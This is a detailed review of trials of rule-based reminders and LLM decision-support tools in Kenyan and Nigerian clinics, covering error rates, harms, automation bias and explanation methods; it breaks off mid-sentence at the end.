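Older trials in Kenya tested much simpler printed reminders based on a fixed rule. *Computer-Generated Reminders and Quality of Pediatric HIV Care in a Resource-Limited Setting* (Were, Nyandiko and colleagues, 2013) studied children under 14 at an HIV referral clinic. For each child in the reminder group, the clinician received a printed summary listing that child's overdue care. Infection Control Today's *Computerized reminders significantly improve HIV care* reports that clinicians completed four times as many overdue tasks with the reminders, including laboratory tests and referrals. The trial randomised children within one clinic, so the same clinicians probably saw children from both groups. Anything they learned from the reminders would have helped the comparison children too, so the trial may understate the effect.

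In *Effect of a clinical decision support system on early action*, Oluoch, Katana and colleagues (2016) randomised 13 clinics in Siaya County, western Kenya. Clinicians there wrote on paper, and a clerk typed the data into the EMR. At seven clinics, the EMR checked CD4 counts against the national criteria for HIV treatment failure, such as a count below half the patient's earlier peak. When a patient met a criterion, the clerk printed an alert with a recommended action, such as a viral load test, and filed it on top of the patient's notes. Clinicians could override the recommendation but had to give a reason. The six comparison clinics had the same EMR without these alerts and relied on weekly summary reports.

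Clinicians took appropriate action for 55% of the patients with treatment failure at the alert clinics and 30% at the other clinics. The median time to action was 13 days at the alert clinics, compared with 47 at the others. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few clinics. The odds ratio was 3.18, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 9.87. The alerts were rare by Penda's standards. Across all 13 clinics, including those where researchers generated the alerts only afterwards, the rules produced 7,192 alerts in a year, or about two per clinic per working day. Even at this low rate, 45% of the treatment-failure alerts at the alert clinics led to no appropriate recorded action.

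The same trial tested alerts about patients who missed appointments. Staff at the comparison clinics got a weekly list of these patients. At the alert clinics, the EMR also printed a note for each patient's file, with the number of days since the missed appointment and a recommended action. *A clinical decision support system is associated with reduced loss to follow-up* (Oluoch, Cornet and colleagues, 2021) reports that 32.8% of patients at the alert clinics became lost to follow-up, compared with 45.6% at the comparison clinics. Some of the gap may come from better records, because the note also prompted staff to update the status of patients who had died or transferred. The clinics differed much less in the share of lost patients whom staff brought back, which was 30.6% at the alert clinics and 25.8% at the others.

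Another Kenyan programme kept its reminders on the screen until the clinician made a decision. *Implementation of a Cloud-Based Electronic Medical Record to Reduce Gaps* (2015) covers 1,346 patients who qualified for HIV drugs but had not started them. Each had a reminder in the record, and the data team got a daily list. The share of patients waiting for treatment fell from 29.6% to 6.2%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes that came with the new EMR may account for part of the fall.

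These reminders were easier to check and act on than AI Consult's alerts. A clinician can check an overdue test against the file in seconds, and the reminder comes with one specific action. An LLM can cover nearly any condition, but many of its alerts are opinions that take longer to check. The trials also don't show whether rule-based reminders would work as well in worse-equipped places, since the Siaya researchers excluded seven of 20 clinics because they lacked reliable power, a secure place for a computer or a permanent data clerk. Clinics that already have good rules should probably keep them for simple facts and use an LLM where nobody can write a rule. Rule-based advice is still used for viral load testing in Lesotho. *Integrating clinical decision support and mobile health for differentiated HIV service delivery* describes an app there that calculates the date of each patient's next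 test from the last result.

### When to interrupt, list or stay silent

An interruption is justified when ignoring the problem could cause serious harm, the alert is usually right, and the clinician can still act on it during the visit. Alerts that a feverish child's temperature hasn't been recorded or that a prescribed drug is unsafe in early pregnancy meet these conditions. The clinician should also be able to verify the problem quickly. At Penda's rates, a clinician who sees five or six patients an hour would get a red alert in about two of those visits. Each new kind of red alert takes some attention away from the others.

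Less urgent or less certain advice can appear beside the record without blocking it. Penda's yellow bell is meant to do this, and a printed note on top of a paper file does much the same. The Siaya results suggest putting such a note in the patient's record even when staff also have a list, because a clinician who opens the file will see the note without having to remember the list.

Lists suit work that somebody else can do later, such as phoning patients or arranging overdue tests. Kenya's treatment-interruption flags belong on a list, since most of them are false alarms. If they appeared as pop-ups, clinicians would learn to click through pop-ups, including warnings about unsafe drugs. A named person has to be responsible for each list and have time set aside for it, and should be able to remove patients once someone has dealt with them.

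The EMR should show no alert when the clinic can't carry out the advice or the clinician has already answered the same alert with a good reason. It should also wait until she has finished the relevant part of the note. When no alert appears, clinicians may not know whether the check has run. Clinicians at Penda sat waiting for alerts, so a small sign that the check has run is useful. "Check complete" would be a more accurate label than a tick, which clinicians may read as approval. Vyonne Njeri, the Penda clinical officer, took some of the tool's feedback to mean that she was on the right track, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), but the physicians found errors in 21% of the diagnoses and 34% of the treatments that ended in green.

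Even if a new alert seems obviously useful, it should start in shadow mode, where the system records each alert without showing it to clinicians. After two weeks, the clinic can count how many pop-ups each clinician would have had in a shift and ask a senior colleague to review 50 of them. If she would have dismissed most of them, the alert needs a higher threshold or should appear on a list instead of as a pop-up.

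## Do these tools improve care?

A clinician can follow a correct alert without any visible benefit to the patient. For example, dropping an unnecessary antibiotic improves a child's prescription, but most children with watery diarrhoea recover with or without the drug. Studies of LLM decision support have found clear improvements in clinicians' notes, but the improvements look much smaller to doctors who have examined the same patients. In Penda's randomised trial, the tool didn't measurably reduce treatment failures.

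### Fewer errors in Penda's notes

For 11 weeks in early 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 Nairobi clinics access to AI Consult, which checks their notes during the visit. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits by 106 clinicians, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The raters didn't know that the study was about a tool or which clinicians had it. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

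The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards. The error rates in the last column follow from the other two.

| | Reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Visits with the tool per error avoided | Error rate without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 | 28% and 19% |
| Investigations | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 | 35% and 29% |
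| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 | 57% and 49% |

These reductions are worthwhile for a clinic network with 400,000 visits a year, but the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool.

OpenAI had an interest in the result. It makes the model behind AI Consult, paid for the study, chose the physician raters and employed seven of the 18 authors. Most of the others worked for Penda. Random assignment and raters who didn't know which group each case came from reduce the risk of bias, but an independent team should repeat the study.

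The results also reflect the combined effect of the tool and the coaching and ranking that Penda introduced in March. In February, the first month, Penda offered clinicians only training and was still repairing faults. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool that month and diagnostic errors were 6% lower, but both differences could be due to chance. A clinic that installs similar software without the coaching would probably see results closer to February's.

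When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on treatment errors was only slightly better than chance. The published agreement score implies that they agreed about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences, so the true reduction in errors could be larger. It could also be smaller if the physicians favored fuller notes, because a typical note by the end of the study had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Two of OpenAI's models also rated the notes, and their ratings showed larger improvements than the physicians' did, including 46% fewer history errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because clinicians with the tool were already writing their notes for an LLM to read.

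Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit and reached 39% of them. Of those, 3.8% in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Unplanned return visits were about equally common, at 6.0% and 6.2%. Patients' behaviour after a visit may be a poor guide to its quality. Those who received any drugs the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because the first group had got the drugs they came for.

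### Treatment failure in the randomised trial

Four days after the quality study ended, Penda's clinics began a trial with more independent backing. The Gates Foundation funded it, and PATH, a global health non-profit, was the sponsor. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

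Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same EMR with the tool switched off. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients, excluding anyone who needed emergency care. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported problem. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group each patient was in. Treatment failure included a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned need for higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death.

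Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). The raw odds ratio was 1.08, which slightly favours the comparison group. The adjusted odds ratio, the trial's main result, was 0.77, which favours AI Consult, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial didn't show a difference between the groups.

The two odds ratios can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but 9% of those in the comparison group. The Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI Consult group and 13% of the comparison group. In the quality study, Penda had divided the clinicians into groups within each clinic, but the trial seems to have randomised them across the whole network.

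In a hypothetical example, the tool prevents a quarter of treatment failures at each of two clinics, but Clinic A's patients are sicker than Clinic B's.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful when their results are combined, because most of the patients seen with it were at the clinic where more treatments fail. An adjusted analysis largely avoids this problem by comparing clinicians within the same clinic. The uneven patient numbers across clinics in the trial make this explanation likely but don't prove it, because these figures are counts of patients, not treatment failures.

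The US broadcaster NPR, in a report republished by WEMU, described the trial's result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, while noting that it wasn't statistically significant. The 23% comes from subtracting the adjusted odds ratio, 0.77, from 1. It is misleading because readers will assume that fewer treatments failed in the AI Consult group, when slightly more did. The odds of failure were lower only after adjustment, and the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The central estimate amounts to only five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

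The estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these aren't 14 separate confirmations. There were only about 12 failures per clinic, and the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Scaling up their calculation implies that a trial would need about 50,000 patients to reliably detect a 23% reduction. The trial's design and setting could also have hidden a modest benefit. Clinicians in both groups worked side by side and could exchange ideas, and Penda already audits its clinicians' work, which leaves less to improve. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool.

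### Better notes and cheaper antibiotics

The expert panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the recorded diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the EMR let clinicians copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may have partly been rating text written by the LLM.

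Although ratings for diagnosis and treatment were higher with the tool, counts of what clinicians did for patients showed no comparable gain. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked with the tool and 5.5% of those checked without it. In each group, they started treatment for fewer than a quarter of the newly diagnosed patients. None of these differences is statistically significant, but some of the groups were too small to rule out a real improvement.

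Running the LLM cost about 4 US cents per patient, or $16,000 a year at Penda's volume. Average spending on antibiotics was $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it. After adjustment, the difference was 15 cents (confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), nearly four times the cost of running the model. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial and looked at several types of drug, which makes a chance finding more likely. The 4-cent figure also excludes the cost of building the tool into the EMR and training clinicians to use it.

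### Rare harms

During the trial, 27 patients went to hospital and six died. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones. If a harm occurs in none of 4,693 patients, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560, which could mean about 250 patients a year at Penda. This estimate holds only if reviewers would recognise a harm caused by bad advice, which can be hard when the patient was already ill.

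The study enrolled far too few patients for a direct comparison of deaths and hospital admissions. These events occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with both a large reduction in the odds and a near doubling. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that a meaningful difference would require about 139,000, some 14 times the number enrolled.

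Safety reports on individual cases can reveal dangers that averages hide, but they cover only the harm that somebody notices. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the earlier quality study, seven about patients in the AI Consult group and five about the others. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk. One report concerned a young adult in the comparison group who had chest pain and a fast heartbeat and later died. AI Consult was running in shadow mode, hidden from the clinician, and had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Nobody can know whether the patient would have lived if the clinician had seen the alerts.

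### Doctors who examined the same patients

The strongest results from Penda come from physicians who read patients' notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) added the judgement of doctors who had seen the patients. The study included 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient first saw a community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma and is often the main provider in rural public clinics. The health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and wrote a revised plan.

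A physician then examined the patient independently and chose the treatment, so the LLM's advice never affected patients' care. Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms extra tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. After the results came back, the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. Because both plans were for the same patient, differences between clinics couldn't distort the comparison as they could in Nairobi. A software fault put the unassisted plan first for the early patients, so the ratings come only from the later ones.

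After reading the feedback, health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. In 95% of cases, they said the feedback had helped them provide better care. The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell from 38% to 36%, but tests that the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. Errors in diagnosis didn't change.

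Academic physicians in Kano also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, with two reviewers per patient. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and that share fell by 16 percentage points after the LLM's feedback. The physicians who had examined the same patients found errors in 93% of the original plans and a fall of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The size of this disagreement is uncertain because, with so few patients, the confidence intervals overlap. These patients also aren't typical, because the researchers chose cases where the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the original and revised plans.

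Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to do more for them, and the academics gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The study can't show which group was right. The academics may have better understood the long-term danger, but a physician who has talked to a patient may know that she came about a painful knee and is unlikely to keep taking blood pressure tablets for years.

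### Laboratory results

Test results don't depend on either group's opinion. The percentages in the table are shares of the patients in the analysis for each condition.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an abnormal result | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
| Tested in the health worker's original plan | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Tested in the revised plan | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
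| Tested by the physician | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Effect of the feedback | Removed 31 tests, 1 of them positive | Added 15 tests, 1 of them positive | Added 27 tests, 1 of them positive |

Removing malaria tests was mostly sensible because the study took place in the dry season and few patients had malaria. In the one case where the test was positive, the LLM had advised the health worker to confirm a positive result before treating, but the health worker mistakenly deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

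The added anaemia tests were badly targeted. Only one in 27 (3.7%) was positive, while 10.9% of all patients in the anaemia analysis had the condition. Testing patients at random would probably have found more cases. The added urine tests did slightly better than random choice, and at about 50 US cents each they may still be worth doing. Across the three conditions, the share of wrong treatment decisions fell only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%.

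The laboratory results also show that agreement with a physician's plan is only a rough measure of good care. Physicians also failed to order a test for most patients with anaemia, and missed about as many cases as the health workers did.

### Better information for the LLM

Abaluck and colleagues tested whether the LLM gave poor advice because the health workers' notes were poor. They kept each health worker's diagnosis and plan but replaced the recorded symptoms and examination findings with the physician's. They then sent the combined note to the LLM with the original prompt and used a second LLM, GPT-5, to judge whether each recommendation would bring the plan closer to the physician's.

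The LLM's advice about laboratory tests improved. Recommendations that would bring the testing plan closer to the physician's rose from 37 to 47 per 100 patients, and those that would move it further away fell from 49 to 42. Advice about prescriptions did not clearly change. Across all types of advice, the LLM still made about 125 recommendations per 100 patients that would move the plan further from the physician's.

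Incomplete notes therefore explain only part of the problem. The physician's notes may also have been incomplete, and some advice that differed from the physician's plan may have been right. Even so, fuller notes alone are unlikely to make a mediocre tool good.

### What reviewers can learn from notes

A reviewer can tell from the notes alone whether a plan fits the recorded facts. For example, the reviewer can spot malaria drugs prescribed to a child with a negative malaria test, or a dose too high for the child's weight. Reviewing notes is also cheap enough to cover thousands of visits.

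A reviewer reading a clinician's note can't tell whether the recorded facts are true or complete. Suppose a clinician sees a coughing child and doesn't count the child's breaths. An alert flags the missing count, and the clinician glances at the child and types "30 breaths per minute". The reviewer will score the note higher, although the true figure may be 55 and the child may have pneumonia. If the alert had led the clinician to count properly, the note would look equally good, but the child would be much better off.

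This affects some of Penda's findings more than others. The 32% reduction in history errors is the most doubtful evidence of better care, because clinicians can improve a recorded history just by typing more. The reduction in treatment errors is more convincing, because reviewers could see which drugs the clinician had prescribed, and inappropriate prescriptions were less common with the tool. But if the recorded diagnosis is wrong, an inappropriate prescription can look appropriate.

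Re-examining patients can also produce biased ratings. In Kano, the physicians knew their own plan before they rated the health worker's, so they may have judged a plan wrong just because it differed from theirs. A clinic can use both methods at modest cost by reviewing notes routinely and having a senior clinician re-examine a small random sample of patients before they go home.

### What a newer model might change

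The trial tested GPT-4o, which is several generations old as of late 2026. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and describe their results as a benchmark for their time.

A better model should make fewer mistakes with the information it has, such as misreading shorthand, misidentifying local medicines or choosing tests that don't fit the symptoms. It might also find more of the errors that GPT-4o missed. Physicians found a treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a green tick. Red alerts have less room to improve, since the expert panel already rated 92% of those it reviewed as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

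Newer models can still recommend too much. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) reports on a US test in which six LLMs, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both newer than GPT-4o), drafted replies to patients' messages. The models tended to go straight to a diagnosis or treatment where clinicians would have asked questions first. However, drafting messages is a different task from checking notes, and these models are no longer the latest.

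Other limits have little to do with the model. It can't detect a heart murmur if nobody has listened to the chest, and its advice doesn't help if the clinician ignores it or the pharmacy has run out of the drug. Most primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does. Because treatment fails for only about 20 patients in 1,000, even an excellent tool could prevent only a few failures per 1,000 visits, and proving that effect would take a very large trial.

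### Trials of risk scores

There is less evidence that risk scores improve care. As of early December 2026, no randomised comparison of HIV clinics with and without scores that predict missed visits appears to have reported results.

*Machine Learning in HIV Care and Antiretroviral Therapy*, a systematic review, wrongly credits the Nigerian model with the fall in treatment interruptions that Ogbechie and colleagues reported. The fall came before the model's field test.

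The most informative evidence should come from the Eldoret trial at AMPATH, a large HIV programme in western Kenya that has used electronic records for nearly two decades. The trial was due to finish at the end of October 2026. According to the registry entry in MedPath's *Data Science and Qualitative Research for Decision Support*, it covers 30 clinics and uses a stepped-wedge design, in which all clinics start without the scores and groups of them begin using the scores at different times, in random order. At each stage, researchers can compare clinics that have switched with those still waiting, which helps separate the effect of the scores from changes that affect every clinic, such as better attendance after the rains end.

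The trial measures the share of visits that patients make by the appointment date and the share they make within seven days of it. It also measures how many patients have a suppressed viral load, meaning that treatment has reduced the virus in the blood to a very low level, both as a share of those tested and as a share of those due for a test. These two shares can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 patients are due for a test, 80 are tested and 76 have a suppressed viral load. That is 95% of those tested and 76% of those due. If outreach brings in ten more patients, six of them with a suppressed viral load, the share of those tested falls to 91% while the share of those due rises to 82%. A programme that looked only at patients tested would conclude that outreach had made care worse.

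The only results so far come from the non-randomised comparison that aidsmap reported. Flagged patients whom staff called were slightly more likely to come on time. Joseph Hogan presented the results in February 2026 at CROI, a major annual HIV conference, according to the session list in *Machines, Models, and Messages* (2026).

Another 2026 trial, *Integrating clinical decision support and mobile health for differentiated HIV service delivery*, randomised 18 rural, nurse-led clinics in Lesotho. It can't show whether decision support alone improves care, because it tested decision support and mobile health services as a package. It is also a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show that a new approach is not much worse than the usual one.

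The AMPATH trial compares clinics that use the model's scores to guide outreach with clinics that don't, so any benefit could come from the model or simply from phoning more patients before their visits. To separate these effects, the trial would need a third group of clinics that made the same number of calls using a simple list of patients who were late for their last visit.

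## Do clinicians catch wrong advice, and do explanations help?

The safeguard usually cited against wrong software advice is that the clinician makes the final decision. At Penda, for example, a clinical officer can dismiss any alert. This protects patients only if clinicians mostly reject bad advice and accept good advice. Studies in Kenya and Nigeria have measured both, and clinicians did poorly at each.

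### Harmful advice in Kenyan records

In the safety study by Agweyu and colleagues, 30 Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when Penda's clinicians still had to press a button to get the LLM's advice. The doctors compared the clinician's first note, the LLM's answer and the final note.

The LLM invented or misstated something in 50 answers (3.4%). In one, it said there were no signs of dehydration, although the clinician had written nothing about hydration. Potentially harmful recommendations were more common, appearing in 115 answers (7.8%). Most often, the LLM suggested an inappropriate drug or left out a critical alternative diagnosis. The doctors rated 37 of the 115 as major safety concerns and the rest as minor. Clinicians adopted this advice in 67 final notes, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and found no patient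 who had come to harm.

The LLM's advice also helped clinicians remove risks. In 547 visits, the clinician's first note already contained a safety problem. After reading the LLM's answer, clinicians fully removed the problem in 67 of these visits and partly removed it in 51. (The study's abstract describes all 118 as fully removed, but its results don't support that.) In 362 other visits, the LLM gave helpful guidance but the clinician went ahead with the risky plan. That is over five times the number of visits in which clinicians adopted harmful advice.

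Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. It is more likely that the harmful advice was easier to follow than that clinicians preferred it. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas to adopt helpful advice she has to change her plan and perhaps explain the change to the patient. The re-examination didn't cover the minor concerns, so this may not explain the whole gap.

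An endorsement can still cause harm, because a clinician who asks for a second opinion and gets agreement has less reason to look at the problem again.

### An audit that found no harm

Korom and colleagues describe Penda's own audit of the same version, which found no unsafe advice. All 99 answers that the quality team could score got at least a neutral 3 out of 5.

The audit found no harm in 99 answers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If 7.8% of answers had been harmful by the audit's standard, a random sample of 99 would contain no harmful answers only about once in 3,000 tries, so the small sample can't explain the whole difference. It could explain why the audit found no major concerns. These occurred in 2.5% of the answers in the safety study, and at that rate about one sample in 12 would have none.

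The rest of the gap probably comes from what the reviewers counted as harmful. Penda's team gave each answer one overall score and reserved a 1 for "actively harmful" advice. An answer with several useful paragraphs and one bad suggestion could easily get a 3. The doctors in the safety study answered a separate question about harm, and they counted a missed alternative diagnosis as harmful even if the rest of the answer was sound.

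The reviewers also differed. Penda's quality team was judging a tool that its own organisation had built, while the 30 doctors applied through an open recruitment, although Penda ran it and employed the organisers. Outside reviewers also disagree about safety. One of the 30 doctors raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study of health workers' answers to patients, the clinicians who rated safety had an agreement score of only 0.44 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Published harm rates for these tools are hard to interpret without knowing how harm was defined.

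### Red alerts that clinicians didn't follow

The later, automatic version of AI Consult gave better advice, at least in its red alerts. In the randomised trial, the expert panel rated 4.2% of 1,000 red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these visits, and Agweyu and colleagues report that the panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

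The panel rated only 82 of the alerts as neutral or worse, so at least 634 of those 716 unjustified decisions were failures to use good advice.

The panel read notes but didn't see the patients, so it may have judged too harshly. A clinician who ignores a recommendation for a blood test may know that the patient can't pay for it. But it's hard to believe that hundreds of these decisions had a good reason that nobody wrote down.

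Calling the clinician's decision a safeguard also assumes that her judgement is better than the tool's. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised experiments in which doctors used an LLM on diagnostic or treatment tasks. Doctors with the LLM did not automatically outperform the LLM alone in any of them. In the first, GPT-4 did well by itself, but giving doctors access to it didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. This is limited evidence about clinics, because in a written case someone has already examined the patient and recorded the relevant facts. Still, it suggests that clinicians can introduce errors by overriding alerts.

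### Choosing between good and bad suggestions

In Kano, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each change the LLM recommended with the plan of the physician who examined the same patient. The LLM recommended 3.75 changes per patient, despite a prompt to be concise. About 53% of the changes would have moved the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

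The health workers followed 34% of the recommendations. Of those they followed, 58% moved the plan closer to the physician's, barely more than the 53% expected if they had picked recommendations at random.

The paper's counts also allow a comparison by type of recommendation:

| Type of recommendation | Followed, if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
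|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

The health workers filtered the LLM's suggestions about drugs and about what to tell the patient, but they hardly filtered its suggestions about laboratory tests, where its advice was worst. They may have thought an extra test was harmless, especially as they weren't treating the patients and nobody had to pay for what they ordered. The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard, since physicians missed most cases of anaemia.

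Health workers reported few of their doubts about the LLM to the researchers. A short survey after each patient asked whether the LLM had made an error, and they reported one in 0.5% of visits, or about three times in 642. In the exit survey, 56% agreed that the LLM contained errors. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who noticed one error in 30 visits would agree with the exit question. But if errors were spread evenly, health workers must have noticed one in about 2.6% of visits for 56% of them to have seen at least one, which is roughly five times the rate they reported. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that having to explain each reported error discouraged health workers from reporting them.

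### Experiments with planted errors

Unlike field studies, experiments can show what a clinician would have decided without the advice, because researchers can change the advice while keeping the case the same. These experiments have repeatedly found automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to reject it.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o, the model Penda uses. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice for three of the cases.

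Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not lower scores in the three cases with sound advice, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors in both groups looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read it was probably larger.

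The trial had no group without advice, so part of the difference may have arisen because the second group missed out on helpful advice, rather than because errors misled it. Other research suggests that wrong advice does reduce accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals, whose accuracy was much lower with wrong advice than with no advice. The review also reports that juniors, non-specialists and people who find the advice difficult to check agree with wrong advice more often. A clinical officer working alone with few laboratory tests is a non-specialist who would find advice difficult to check.

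Experience helps clinicians catch wrong advice, but only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who thought an AI system was suggesting how to classify mammograms. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

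These experiments planted far more errors than AI Consult seems to make, so they exaggerate the total harm to expect in a clinic, but not necessarily the chance that a clinician will miss a particular error. A clinician who has seen 20 correct alerts in a row may read the next one less carefully than a doctor who knows she is in a study.

Clinicians also missed errors made by older software. *Black Box Warning* recounts a study in which they accepted a quarter of the software's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. In about 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs.

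Some evidence, however, suggests that doctors don't simply copy an AI's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist visits, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a comparison of whole sets of notes would probably miss a few patients whose doctors had accepted a wrong suggestion.

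### Learning from the tool, or losing skills

A clinician who relies on alerts for years might get worse at noticing problems without them. Agweyu and colleagues raise this risk in their trial report and cite a study at several colonoscopy centres on whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. That study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could also have affected its result.

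Early evidence from Penda suggests that clinicians learned from the tool, because fewer visits began with a red alert as they got used to it. Eight of the staff whom Obong'o and colleagues interviewed also said the tool was useful for learning.

But the tool was running the whole time. A clinician may enter the temperature because she knows a red box will appear if she doesn't, and stop entering it once the tool is removed. Obong'o and colleagues didn't study dependence, and they note that hardly anyone has studied what happens to care when such a tool is withdrawn. New graduates may be most at risk, because they could start work with the tool and never practise without it.

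Penda could test this cheaply by switching off the alerts for a few randomly chosen clinicians for two weeks while keeping the tool running in shadow mode. It could then compare the errors in their notes with those of colleagues who had never had access. If the first group made more errors, the tool would have weakened their skills. This matters for safety because clinicians have to work without the tool when connections fail.

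### What a list of factors explains

Many people hope that explanations will help clinicians catch wrong advice. The most common explanation of a risk score lists the factors that raised or lowered the patient's score, often with a number for each called a SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) value.

Suppose a model predicts an average risk of treatment interruption of 5%. One patient collects drugs monthly and lives far from the clinic, and the model gives her a risk of 15%. To divide the extra 10 points between the two factors, the software tells the model about them one at a time. With only the monthly supply known, the prediction is 9%. With only the distance known, it is 7%. The amount each factor adds depends on which comes first, so SHAP takes the average over all orders:

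| Order | Added by monthly supply | Added by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Supply first | 9 − 5 = 4 | 15 − 9 = 6 |
| Distance first | 15 − 7 = 8 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| SHAP value (average) | 6 | 4 |

The values always add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average, here 6 + 4 = 10. Fifteen factors can be ordered in over a trillion ways, so the software tries only a sample.

In *Prediction of First and Multiple Antiretroviral Therapy Interruptions*, Salami and colleagues calculated SHAP values for their Kenyan model using 25 random orders of its inputs. "Patient A" scored 2.051 on the model's own scale, which isn't a percentage, compared with an average of 1.516. The main reasons for the 0.535 difference included a one-month drug supply, a viral load between 200 and 999, and never having defaulted on an appointment. "Patient B" scored very low, partly because of earlier missed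 and defaulted appointments.

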